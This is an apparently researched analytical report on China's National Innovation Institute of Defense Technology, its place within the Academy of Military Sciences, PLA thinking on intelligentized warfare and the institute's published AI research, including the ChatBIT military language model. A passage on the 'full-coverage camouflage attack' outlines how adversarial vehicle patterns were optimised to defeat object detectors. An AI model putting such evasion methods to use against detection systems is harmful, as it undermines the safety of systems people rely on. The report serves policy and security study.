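# The National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology and Its Place in Chinese Military AI

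## What the institute is and which organisations it works alongside

The National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology (NIIDT, 国防科技创新研究院) is a research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It works in Beijing on new technology with military uses and has centres for artificial intelligence and unmanned systems. It is part of the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's highest-level research institute. The PLA created NIIDT while reorganising its academies and universities in 2017 and 2018. More recent papers by NIIDT staff often use a shorter English name for the institute, the Defense Innovation Institute, and some translators prefer the literal "National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Research Institute".

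The institute was founded just after China's leaders made AI a national priority. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan that called for the technology to be "quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation". The American analyst Gregory Allen quotes that line in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In October 2018 Allen also heard Major General Ding Xiangrong tell a Beijing security forum that the aim was to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers" with the help of information technology and intelligent technology. Ding was deputy director of the general office of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body, chaired by Xi Jinping, that commands the PLA. Behind this aim was a hope of leapfrogging the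 United States, because a military with less money and pride invested in aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft might adopt AI faster. These statements concern policy as a whole, so they explain the climate in which the PLA founded NIIDT better than they explain the decision itself.

Most of what outsiders know about the institute's early structure comes from the same report. Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met leaders of its military AI research organisations. According to the CNAS report, NIIDT set up two centres in Beijing in early 2018: the Unmanned Systems Research Center, led by Yan Ye, and the Artificial Intelligence Research Center, led by Dai Huadong. Each had more than 100 research staff. Allen ranked NIIDT among the largest and fastest-growing government AI research organisations in the world, but noted that SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company,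 had roughly 600 full-time researchers at the time, and that Google's subsidiary DeepMind had around 700 staff in all.

The AI centre's open work was basic research on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Allen listed machine learning for robotics, wireless communications, cybersecurity and swarm networking, which lets many small machines share information and act together. He thought the centre probably also did classified work for the military and the intelligence services. He did not estimate its budget, because salaries for Chinese AI researchers varied so much with where they had trained that headcount was a poor guide to spending.

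Allen cites no document for the figure of "more than 200 researchers". The endnote attached to the passage concerns only Dai's university post, so the number may well come from conversation. The figure also dates from 2018, when NIIDT was growing quickly. The institute could be several times larger by now, the PLA could have merged or split the centres, and either director may have moved on. No later count of the same kind seems to be public. The figure is therefore a fair description of NIIDT at the end of its first year, but it should not be taken as its present size.

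### The question of the parent

Contrary to the account above, Allen's report describes NIIDT as a subsidiary of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's main science and engineering university, in Changsha. Elsa Kania, another American specialist on Chinese military technology, placed the institute under AMS in the same year.

Kania's version fits the institute as it now exists. NIIDT's researchers list AMS as the parent organisation and Beijing as the address on their papers, and they have little reason to get their own employer wrong. Allen's report is also loose about the hierarchy when it credits the Ministry of National Defense with founding the two centres. AMS and NUDT both answer to the CMC, and the ministry commands neither.

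The mistake, if it was one, is easy to understand, because people moved between the two institutions. Yang Xuejun, a computer scientist, had been president of NUDT since 2011 when he became president of AMS in July 2017. Dai was a professor in NUDT's College of Computer Science while running the AI centre. NUDT may well have supplied much of the new institute's first staff, some of whom may have kept their university posts. The centres may also have begun inside NUDT and passed to AMS as the reform went on, in which case Allen was right about the moment he described. Two careers are not enough to establish which history is correct, but they show that NIIDT could have had early ties to NUDT while belonging to AMS.

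Yang's appointment also suggests that the PLA wanted AMS to do technical research as well as theory. The academy dates from 1958 and for most of its history concentrated on military thought. In 2002 it had about 500 researchers, who studied strategy and foreign armed forces, wrote reports and speeches for senior commanders, and helped to draft the government's defence white papers. Yang is an engineer who was chief designer of the Yinhe-3 supercomputer at 31 and later of Tianhe-1. The 2017 reform brought laboratories and theorists together in one institution, with Yang in charge. He became a full general in December 2019, and public biographies still list him as the academy's president in 2026.

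NIIDT's position inside AMS matters for a study of influence because its colleagues there write about how the PLA should fight, whereas at a university in Changsha it would have had students instead. Working in the same organisation gives NIIDT's staff only an opportunity for influence, and later sections examine the evidence on whether anyone has used it.

### The organisations around it

The CMC ranks above all the other military bodies described here. It sets priorities and has the authority to turn ideas about fighting into doctrine, the official guidance on how forces fight. Its Science and Technology Commission steers and funds advanced research, including work outside military laboratories. For example, according to an account of Tsinghua University's AI work that CNAS (2018) published in English, a team under the computer scientist Zhang Bo undertook a project on human-machine cooperation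 in combat with more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) from a frontier-innovation programme of the commission. A separate body, the CMC's Equipment Development Department, oversees weapons acquisition, while the services and many individual units place their own orders.

Elsewhere in AMS, scholars still write on strategy, on how wars may change, and on "intelligentized" warfare, the PLA's term for war in which AI is built into weapons, command and support. The academy also has scientific institutes in fields far from computing, including a large medical branch. Work attributed to AMS therefore may not come from NIIDT. In 2024, news reports described a military tool that AMS researchers had built on a language model from the American company Meta, and readers could not tell from the academy's name alone which institute was responsible.

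NUDT both teaches and does research, with about 2,000 faculty members and more than 15,000 students. Its engineers built the Tianhe supercomputers, one of which was the world's fastest from 2013 to 2016. Five other military colleges merged into it in 2017. Many of the PLA's technical officers study there, so even after the reform it remains a natural source of recruits for an institute like NIIDT.

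The PLA National Defense University in Beijing has a similar English name, but it educates senior officers for command and staff work and does not build equipment. Its professors write about strategy and joint operations. Of the military bodies discussed here, it has the closest contact with the future commanders who would have to apply any new doctrine.

State-owned companies do most of the production. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a defence electronics conglomerate, makes radars, communications and command systems, and runs its own research institutes. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study of AI-related military contracts from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists CETC among the state firms that won the most contracts, alongside the aerospace group CASC and the weapons maker NORINCO. NIIDT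 would ordinarily need a company like these, or a smaller supplier, to turn a promising algorithm into equipment that units can use.

Civilian universities contribute research and graduates. The closest to the defence industry are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which *University-industry-government relations of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) universities* lists by name. Beijing has two of them, Beihang University and Beijing Institute of Technology. Harbin also has two, Harbin Engineering University and Harbin Institute of Technology. Another two are in Nanjing, one for aeronautics and astronautics and the other for science and technology, and Northwestern Polytechnical University is in Xi'an. All seven answered to a government commission for the defence industry until 2008. They now belong to MIIT, a civilian ministry, but their older relationships with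 the defence industry continue. The PLA also funds research at universities outside this group, such as Tsinghua.

Private firms bring commercial products and skills under military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian companies, universities and technology into defence work. Ziyan, a drone manufacturer, was already exporting an armed helicopter drone in 2018, which customers could order with missiles or machine guns. That year the government named five large technology companies, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime, its "AI champions". Allen judged that essentially all major Chinese technology firms cooperate extensively with the military and the security services, and pointed to Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which lets the state compel assistance. However, that legal power does not show that a given firm has actually done such work or has ever dealt with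 NIIDT.

In practice these jobs overlap. CETC does research, NUDT builds computers, and AMS now has both theorists and engineers. But NIIDT's role is fairly clear. It is a research organisation with no known authority to issue doctrine or to choose what the PLA buys in quantity, so any influence it has on either must go through other organisations.

### Foreign restrictions

Foreign governments have restricted several of these organisations, but NIIDT has no entry under its own name on the two main North American lists for research security.

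Of the two lists, Canada's covers AMS more broadly. Canada's federal granting councils will not fund work in a sensitive technology area if any researcher on the grant is affiliated with a listed institution or receives money from one. The January 2024 version, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024), includes AMS, its medical academy, NUDT, the National Defense University and an academy belonging to CETC. A scientist who signs as "NIIDT, Academy of Military Sciences" would presumably fall under the AMS entry. The department also warns that unlisted institutions may still pose a risk, so the lack of a separate entry for NIIDT does not clear it.

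The gap is wider in the United States. Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 requires the Pentagon to publish a list of foreign institutions involved in what it calls "problematic activities" connected with unauthorised technology transfer. The July 2026 version, available in the University of Pittsburgh's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, has entries for NUDT, the National Defense University and the Academy of Military Medical Sciences with its affiliates, but not for AMS as a whole. It also includes all of the Seven Sons, so a civilian university in Harbin is restricted by name while the PLA's own AI institute is not. According to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions and risk data, the Pentagon has been unable to fund fundamental research involving any listed institution since the start of fiscal year 2026.

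Export controls cover goods and technology rather than grants. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American items, and NUDT has been on it since 2015. In December 2021 the department added the AMS medical academy and 11 of its institutes, in a round of listings that Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 37 Entities to Entity List for Supporting Chinese, Iranian Militaries* (2021) covers. The department's stated concern was biotechnology, and the action should not be read as a listing of NIIDT. The department often amends the list, so an exporter would have to check the current version for the institute's name.

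### What outsiders have to work with

Researchers abroad have to trace NIIDT's influence through military writings, research papers, patents and procurement records. These are plentiful for the PLA as a whole. For one study of how the PLA is adopting AI, the American research organisation RAND (2026) gathered more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals over about a year and a half. Much less is available on any single institute, and the PLA does not publicise its internal debates, classified results or most sensitive purchases. Failing to find NIIDT in the open record is therefore weak evidence that it was not involved.

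## What Chinese military writings say about intelligentized warfare

Chinese officers and defence scholars have published thousands of articles on AI and the future of war, and these show what the PLA hopes to gain from institutes like NIIDT. Most start from an official scheme that divides the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives the forces large numbers of modern weapons. Informatization connects those weapons through information technology so they can produce and share data. Intelligentization (智能化) uses AI to interpret the data, speed up decisions and let some weapons operate by themselves. The PLA has not published a precise definition of this last stage. In the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) considers the vagueness deliberate.

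### How the idea became policy

The idea of intelligentized warfare is slightly older than the AlphaGo match that made it popular. In January 2016 *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, carried an article on the dawn of an intelligentized military revolution. That March, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. The game has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and PLA thinkers saw a parallel with command in war, where a general also has to judge a whole situation without calculating every outcome. *China Military Science*, the journal of AMS, organised a workshop on the match and on AI in command decisions, and published a summary in April. CETC and NUDT began running seminars on military AI the same year, so engineers from industry and the PLA joined the discussion almost from the start.

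Xi Jinping turned the discussion into policy in October 2017, when he told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization. That year, the PLA National Defense University revised its textbook *Science of Military Strategy* and added a section on military competition in AI. The revision came only two years after the previous edition, which had appeared 16 years after the one before it. The university's professors may have thought AI was urgent, although they also had to account for the PLA's reorganisation.

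In May 2018 Xi visited AMS and called on it to become a high-level research institution to support the Party's plans for a strong military. According to Bresnick, the PLA also directed the reformed academy to combine emerging technologies with new ideas about operations. This instruction is the best reason to expect that engineers at NIIDT, then only months old, had some effect on military thought.

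Official language has slowly grown firmer since then. The five-year plan adopted in 2021 told the military to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. In March 2026, ten years after the AlphaGo workshop, a military spokesman for the first time named intelligentization among the priorities for defence spending, as Guo (2026) reported in *国防支出首提“智能化”* for the newspaper *Global Times*. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military expert, told Guo that the PLA had basically completed mechanization and made important progress on informatization, but had only just begun work on intelligentization.

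Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, at a Politburo study session. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and a better network information system, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The Chinese version, 新华社's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), uses the word 智能化 here, so Xi meant intelligentization in the full sense. It also includes "gradually", which is less urgent than his wording in 2017. Sun Zheng, who briefed the Politburo that day, came from the CMC's strategic planning office, though a single briefing is little evidence of whose advice counts.

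### What AI would do in the kill chain

PLA writers want AI to shorten the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, so that their side can act before the enemy understands what is happening. The fullest recent survey of their work is RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), which covers PLA-affiliated journals from January 2024 to July 2025.

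The journals are only loosely "PLA-affiliated". Some belong to military universities, while others, such as *Acta Automatica Sinica*, are leading Chinese technical journals in which military researchers often publish. The collection also includes newspaper reports and commentary, and the RAND team could read only the abstracts of some journal articles. The sample is a good guide to what interests military researchers but not to which articles mattered to commanders, and the team acknowledges that it had no reliable way to rank them.

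Wang and colleagues sort the research into four themes, which are parts of one system. The largest theme is the use of AI at each step of the chain. Researchers train algorithms to spot small targets, classify them, track them and guide missiles towards them. A team at the Air Force Engineering University has worked on predicting what an unmanned aircraft intends to do, because a defender who can tell an attack drone from a decoy wastes fewer missiles.

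The second theme is combining information from land, sea, air, space and computer networks, which helps commanders make these steps work better. At present, systems built for one domain often work in isolation, and nobody sees the whole situation. The third theme is cooperation among many machines, especially drone swarms, whose members have to keep formation, avoid collisions and divide up targets. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that NUDT researchers were testing swarm software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. All of this depends on the fourth theme, moving data quickly despite jamming and limited bandwidth.

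In a January 2025 *PLA Daily* article, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, describe an "order dispatch" model for matching weapons to targets, a term familiar from delivery and ride-hailing apps. Commanders would post a live list of targets instead of assigning each one to a particular weapon in advance. Software would compare what each available weapon could do, assign a suitable one to each target and coordinate fire from different services. In principle, this saves time and makes the force harder to disrupt, since no strike depends on one launcher.

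Most of this is still conceptual. Wang and colleagues found reports from the army, navy and air force that units use AI to manage warehouses, and many accounts of AI in training. They found only concepts for faster combat decisions and cooperation between machines, with no evidence that units in the field use them. NUDT has tested swarms, but only as experiments. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, because newspapers can write more freely about warehouses than about targeting systems.

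### How people and machines would share command

Faster machines leave commanders less time, so PLA writers also have to explain what people would still do. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, which *PLA Daily* published on 24 November, Zhang and Meng (2026) assign qualitative judgements to people and quantitative work to machines. Algorithms would combine data from many sources within seconds, remove what is irrelevant and estimate what the enemy is likely to do. The commander would set priorities, weigh values and think creatively.

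Zhang and Meng expect this to change how commanders choose a plan. A traditional staff looks for the best plan, but in a fast-moving battle the best plan can change before the staff has found it. They therefore argue that commanders should ask the system for several plans, with the odds and drawbacks of each, and pick one that is good enough and easy to adapt. Commanders could also test a hunch against the system, which might recommend the opposite. Soldiers, drones and command posts would each form judgements and share them, so the force could keep working if the enemy destroyed a headquarters.

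The article has little on what a commander should do if the machine's odds are wrong. A person who has seconds to decide, and sees only the information the software has selected, may in practice just approve its advice. China told a United Nations arms-control forum in 2021 that weapons must remain under human control, but Zhang and Meng's formula does not specify how much control that requires.

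*智能时代如何从战争中学习战争*, a November 2026 China Military Online article by Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei, focuses more on how fast the machines learn. It argues that the advantage in mechanized wars went to the side that moved and fired faster, and in informatized wars to the side whose whole system ran faster. In intelligentized war, it would go to the side that improves its systems faster during the fighting. In peacetime, armies know little about each other's real performance, but combat produces large amounts of data from which AI can learn. An aircraft that had met a new enemy tactic could upload its experience to a "combat cloud", and aircraft fighting elsewhere could receive an update within minutes, so a secret weapon might surprise the PLA only once.

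The three authors also want the PLA to study when and how an enemy updates its software, so it can interrupt the updates. Their own scheme would need protection against the same tactic. A faulty or sabotaged update could also spread through the cloud as quickly as a good one, a danger the article does not discuss.

### Why latecomers expect to leap ahead

Bresnick quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the CMC, calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". The phrase refers to a car passing another on a bend, and it expresses the hope of leapfrogging the United States that lay behind China's early policy on military AI.

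Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the Army Engineering University, recently made a similar argument about cost in *China Military Science*. According to *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, a Ukrainian news report (Syzov, 2026), Zhu wrote that relatively small investments could bring China large strategic advantages. He thought self-reliance in new technology would help, especially if China concentrated on hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems. China's large and cheap drone industry makes his argument believable for unmanned systems at least.

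A lack of combat data is a problem for the argument, because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. Syzov notes that the United States, by contrast, used AI to help plan its air campaign against Iran. If Yuan and his co-authors are right that systems learn fastest in combat, then recent wars give the United States an initial advantage that Chinese factories cannot easily match.

### What Chinese experts doubt

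Chinese experts have written openly about the problems with military AI for years. Bresnick collected 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of those, people in the defence industry 16 and academics at civilian universities 12, while the other 11 had different or unknown affiliations. Many thought the PLA was behind the American military. They complained about poor data, sensors, standards and testing, and doubted that communications would survive an intense war. Many did not trust AI systems enough to use them in combat, fearing that they might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on their own side.

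Openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career in China, so Bresnick counted advice about what China should develop as evidence of a weakness. This approach is sensible, but it probably treats some ordinary recommendations as admissions.

Complaints about data persisted in 2025. Wang and colleagues found that PLA researchers lacked enough real examples, especially from underwater settings and complicated air combat, and were trying to compensate with synthetic data or algorithms that need fewer examples. Other writers worried about the officers who would use AI. One compared AI to a violin, which is only as good as its player. Writers also feared hidden backdoors, forged signals and maps, false output from language models, and attacks on computing centres or power plants. Some warned of "information cocoons", in which officers see only what fits the patterns the software has already found.

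PLA authors wrote much less about several dangers that worry Western specialists. Wang and colleagues list the spread of weapons of mass destruction, AI acting outside human control, political instability and escalation. They could not tell whether PLA researchers were uninterested in these dangers, discussed them only in restricted journals or left them to civilians.

RAND's finding on escalation needs some care, because Bresnick had found concern about escalation in the earlier articles. His sample included papers on strategic stability and ethics, while many of the journals RAND sampled are for engineers, who would rarely write about how wars start. The RAND study also quotes NUDT scholars who warned that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad. Military writers do discuss escalation, at least when they expect the United States to cause it,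 but they seem less willing to discuss how China's own systems might cause it.

### From articles to doctrine

Unlike articles, doctrine binds the forces. The PLA's nearest equivalent is its operational regulations, which AMS theorists help to draft and outsiders rarely see. In 2019 Elsa Kania found no finalised doctrine for intelligentized warfare. The CMC put a trial outline for joint operations into force in November 2020 but did not publish the text. In 2024 Bresnick wrote that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and none seems to have appeared since.

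But the PLA has changed how it produces theory. Its Regulations on Military Theory Work took effect on 1 March 2026. The full text is not public, but Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, reconstructs the main points from official statements and *PLA Daily* articles. Units are to report problems that existing theory does not solve, and their superiors collect the reports. Research bodies then compete for projects or are assigned them directly. Experts and likely users judge the results together, and data from troop experiments and training feeds back into the work. The regulations also require research on how to win informatized and intelligentized wars.

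These rules govern research, not how commanders fight. They also suggest that the old system worked badly. Tang cites complaints in *PLA Daily* about researchers who set their own agendas, sought quick success and exaggerated their results.

A new edition of the PLA's dictionary of military terms (军语) is closer to doctrine, because it fixes official vocabulary for the whole force. Kang and Jia (2026) report in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向*, published in *PLA Daily* on 29 November, that the PLA has begun to issue the dictionary and that more than 80% of its content is new since the 2011 edition. AMS edited the 2011 edition and its experts helped compile the new one, although the announcement came through the CMC's Science and Technology Commission. The new entries include "unmanned swarm saturation attack" and "bionic robot technology".

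Kang and Jia quote no definition of AI or of intelligentized warfare, so their report does not show that the PLA has settled on a definition of either. An AMS expert told them that the dictionary meets the needs of joint operations under future "informatized" conditions. The expert used the term for the previous stage to describe the new vocabulary, although articles on intelligentized warfare had been appearing for ten years.

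In the supposed route from NIIDT to doctrine, the institute's research would inspire a new concept of operations, a wargame or exercise would test the concept, and AMS theorists would write the result into a regulation. Both ends of this route are documented, since NIIDT does research on AI and AMS helps draft regulations. The PLA's instruction that the academy should join technology to theory is also documented.

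The link between NIIDT's research and AMS theory is mostly inferred. No published account seems to connect a particular NIIDT result with a concept that AMS theorists then adopted. The PLA has taken up AI wargaming, but a well-known Chinese platform, Miaosuan, and a program that plays on it, AlphaWar, came from a civilian body, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The 2026 regulations make it more likely that test results will reach theorists, but they apply to military theory in general, and Tang's account does not mention NIIDT.

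Articles are weak evidence for filling such gaps. An officer may write to win promotion or repeat a slogan, and may know nothing about secret programmes. Bresnick makes no claim about the influence of the authors he studies, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether journal articles predict what the PLA will field. The officers are still worth reading because official plans have faults too. CSET has argued that such plans are poor indicators of how AI develops in practice and that critics can dismiss them as "cheap talk".

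An idea can also appear in the military press well before the PLA makes it official. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote in *PLA Daily* in 2024 that cheap unmanned vehicles could overwhelm an enemy with "cluster saturation attacks", and two years later almost the same phrase entered the dictionary. Zeng was probably using a term already common among specialists, so the timing does not show that his article led to the entry. Tang recommends watching "dissipative warfare", a theory that measures success more by the disorder caused in the enemy's system than by the material destroyed. *PLA Daily* discussed it in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but the PLA has not yet publicly adopted it as doctrine.

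## What papers and patents show about the institute's research

Research papers give the most direct view of NIIDT's work because authors have to name their employer. Staff use both of the institute's English names and write the parent academy's name in several ways, so a search for only one version will miss some papers.

Much of the work published under these names is general engineering with no stated military purpose. The best-known exception is ChatBIT, a language model for military intelligence that made international news in 2024. Only one of its six authors listed NIIDT as an employer.

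### Camouflage, heat and robots

*FCA* (2022), short for "full-coverage camouflage attack", is a good example of NIIDT's work on the weaknesses of AI. Wang Donghua of Zhejiang University and several co-authors at the institute designed a painted pattern that stops detection software from recognising a car. Earlier attacks used a flat printed patch, which tends to fail when the car is viewed from another side or from far away. Wang's team instead wrapped a three-dimensional model of the whole car in a pattern and placed it in realistic scenes. They then ran a detector on the images and adjusted the pattern until the detector performed badly. The pattern also worked on other vehicles and against other detectors.

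The abstract mentions no military use, and makers of self-driving cars worry about the same weakness. But an army that expects an enemy to hunt its vehicles with drones has an obvious interest in such paint, and in whether the enemy's paint could fool its own drones.

Other papers have less direct military uses. In 2021, Chen Xianqi and colleagues at NIIDT and NUDT published a benchmark for neural networks that predict how hot a piece of equipment will get. Engineers who pack many heat-producing components into a small space normally have to run a slow physics simulation for each layout. A network trained on finished simulations can estimate the temperatures almost at once, so engineers can try far more layouts. This would help equally in designing military and civilian satellites.

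These papers show what NIIDT's researchers can do, but they are poor evidence of what the PLA has asked them to work on. Scientists at military institutes build careers on publications, as civilian scientists do, but they can publish only what their superiors clear for release. The published papers therefore probably overrepresent basic methods relative to work that is close to a weapon.

### Where the co-authors work

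Papers also help show where the institute came from. In 2016 Yang Xuejun, soon to be president of AMS, and Dai Huadong, soon to head NIIDT's AI centre, were both at NUDT. That year they and several colleagues published *micROS*, the design of an operating system for groups of robots. Most robot software at the time served single machines. In micROS, each robot repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts, a cycle that the American fighter pilot John Boyd devised to describe combat. The robots also plan together and share what they perceive. The team tested the system on robots that play football.

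At least some of the AI centre's work on robotics and swarms therefore seems to have begun in Changsha. This is further evidence of early ties to NUDT, but it does not show who formally owned the centre.

Chinese-language papers by Shi Dianxi, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning and drones, list as addresses NIIDT, NUDT's computer college, and a centre in the port city of Tianjin whose Chinese name means "Tianjin (Binhai) Artificial Intelligence Military-Civil Fusion Innovation Center". The centre's English name usually omits "military-civil fusion" and appears as the Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center. Some of NIIDT's more recent authors also give a second Beijing address, the Intelligent Game and Decision Laboratory. "Game" is meant here as in game theory, a contest in which each side's best move depends on the other's.

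Shared addresses show that people work together or hold two posts, but not who pays for the work or chooses the topics. These ties still matter for NIIDT's influence because a centre in Tianjin gives the institute a place to work with companies, and the link with NUDT gives it students.

### ChatBIT

ChatBIT was meant to help with open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from public material such as news reports, websites and journals. Analysts have far more of this material than they can read. Language models could help, but they also invent facts. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) considered existing models too unreliable for military use and tried to build a better one.

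The researchers started from LLaMA-13B, a model that Meta had released in February 2023 with 13 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online, meaning that they continued its training on examples of the answers they wanted. The paper's abstract lists LLaMA-13B as the base model, although many accounts name Llama 2, which came out only in July 2023.

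Fine-tuning can be cheap. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung 2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, cites the ChatBIT paper for a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one of the model's matrices, *W*, has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns. Retraining it in full would mean adjusting about 26 million numbers. With LoRA, engineers leave *W* unchanged and add to it the product of two thin matrices, *B* with 5,120 rows and, for example, 8 columns, and *A* with 8 rows and 5,120 columns. Training changes only the roughly 82,000 numbers in *A* and *B*. A university laboratory can afford this, so building a model like ChatBIT does not require the resources of a state programme.

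To test the result, Zhang and colleagues compared it with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that an American university group had made from the same Meta model. They used four standard scores that measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. ChatBIT came out ahead on all four:

| Score | What it compares | ChatBIT's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short sequences of words | 2.39 |
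| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of words | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest run of words in the same order, allowing gaps | 1.59 |

The team concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but these scores can't show that. If the reference answer is "the laboratory is in Maryland", a model that answers "the laboratory is in Virginia" matches four words out of five and is still wrong. A model trained on military dialogues also tends to pick up the vocabulary of the reference answers, whether or not it knows more facts. ChatBIT's small leads are consistent with a modest improvement, but they don't show whether it makes things up less often, which was the original problem.

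Cheung describes two examples that favour ChatBIT. ChatBIT correctly described work on AI, cybersecurity and drones when asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna's answer was wrong. It also gave a detailed explanation of measures that Chinese analysts use to evaluate weapons, while Vicuna's was shallow. Cheung adds that the developers considered the model ready for deployment in question answering and operational support, but two examples that they picked themselves are weak evidence for that.

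Reuters brought ChatBIT to wide attention on 1 November 2024 with Pomfret and Pang's article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. According to the article, the developers planned to use the model first for intelligence analysis and later to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities or computing power, and the research paper did not specify whether it had entered service. China's defence ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not respond to questions.

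Reuters also reported that ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as "ChatGPT-4", but that figure is very weak evidence of ChatBIT's ability. It comes from Vicuna's developers, who had GPT-4 grade answers from several chatbots and found that Vicuna reached about 90% of the quality of the original ChatGPT, which then ran on a weaker model than GPT-4.

Meta's terms forbid military use of its models. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized". However, the company has few ways to enforce its rules once a model is public. Three days after their report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

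Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or pieces of text, used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, since ChatBIT's base model had already learned from about a trillion tokens and fine-tuning needs much less data. Vicuna's developers used only about 70,000 conversations. But Pineau was right to doubt that so few records had given the PLA a new capability. The base model was also 16 months old when the paper came out, a long time in this field.

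Press accounts leave NIIDT's part in the paper unclear. Reuters counted three institutions and named two authors, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, alongside two AMS institutes, but did not say which author belonged to which institute. The paper itself lists four institutions. Li Weiwei is at NIIDT, and Geng is at the academy's Military Science Information Research Center. Three other authors, including the lead author, Zhang Huaping, are at Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons of National Defense, and Wei Shunping is at Minzu University, a civilian university in Beijing.

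The university looks like the senior partner. It supplied half the authors, its usual abbreviation, "BIT", is in the model's name, and the only grant listed came from Beijing's municipal science foundation. Geng's centre, which studies foreign military technology, would have had the most use for the tool. Li Weiwei may have contributed engineering or advice, but the paper's abstract does not specify each author's role. ChatBIT is good evidence that an NIIDT researcher worked with intelligence specialists elsewhere in AMS, but much weaker evidence that the institute had its own programme to build military language models.

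### Who else in the PLA works on the same problems

Within AMS, Geng's information centre has published more visibly than NIIDT on language models in intelligence, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for Recorded Future, an American company that sells information about security threats. In November 2023, researchers from the centre proposed that AI could help analysts learn an unfamiliar technical field quickly, suggest scenarios they had overlooked and check their conclusions for bias. They warned that rivals could plant fake technical documents. They also complained that suitable training texts were scarce, partly because it is hard to train a model on state secrets.

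That last difficulty may explain why Zhang and colleagues collected their data online. It may also limit what such models can learn, because the most valuable intelligence is the hardest to use for training.

Another group from the information centre was cautious about models that handle images, sound and video as well as text. In *The impact of multi-modal large language models*, Wu, Guo and Hou (2024) expected these models to transform work with open-source recordings but thought they were not yet ready for direct use. Their article and the ChatBIT paper appeared in the same issue of a journal published by NUDT. The two articles suggest that in mid-2024 researchers were building prototypes and also writing about how far these were from practical tools.

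Two years later, *Research and insights on multimodal large models in military intelligence* (Lei, Wu and Wang, 2026) surveyed how five such models might serve in future combat. Lei belongs to a numbered PLA unit in Urumqi, in China's far west, and the other two appear to work at AMS. Lei's involvement suggests some interest among possible users as well as specialists, but the survey does not show that the unit has such a model.

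*A Method for Named Entity Recognition in Military Intelligence Domain* (Li, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is a more technical paper from the top of the hierarchy. It describes training a fairly small language model to pick out people, organisations, places and dates from text. Military intelligence has few labelled examples to learn from, so the team combined fine-tuning with retrieval, in which software first looks up relevant expert knowledge and adds it to the question. They reported that this produced an efficient specialist system at low cost. Li and Liu are from a unit of the CMC's Political and Legal Affairs Commission, and Zheng is at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The English title mentions military intelligence, but the Chinese title refers only to "a specific information domain". The Tianjin centre's English name, by contrast, leaves out the military connection, so a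 careful search has to cover both languages.

NUDT's work is more similar to NIIDT's. *A node device-type identification method based on large language models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also combines a language model with retrieval, to identify the type of device at a given point in a computer network. Both network defenders and attackers looking for a way in need this information. The team works at NUDT's electronic engineering college in Hefei, and some members also belong to a provincial cybersecurity laboratory.

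NUDT's research on combat decisions includes *Survey on Large Language Agent Technologies for Intelligent Game Theoretic Decision-making* (Gu, Luo and Zhou, 2025), which reviews software agents that use a language model to choose moves against an opponent. Gu and Luo have long published from NUDT's college of intelligence science. The Beijing laboratory whose address some NIIDT authors use works on overlapping topics, so the two institutions are probably either partners or competitors in this area. The article surveys existing research and does not present a new system that a commander could use.

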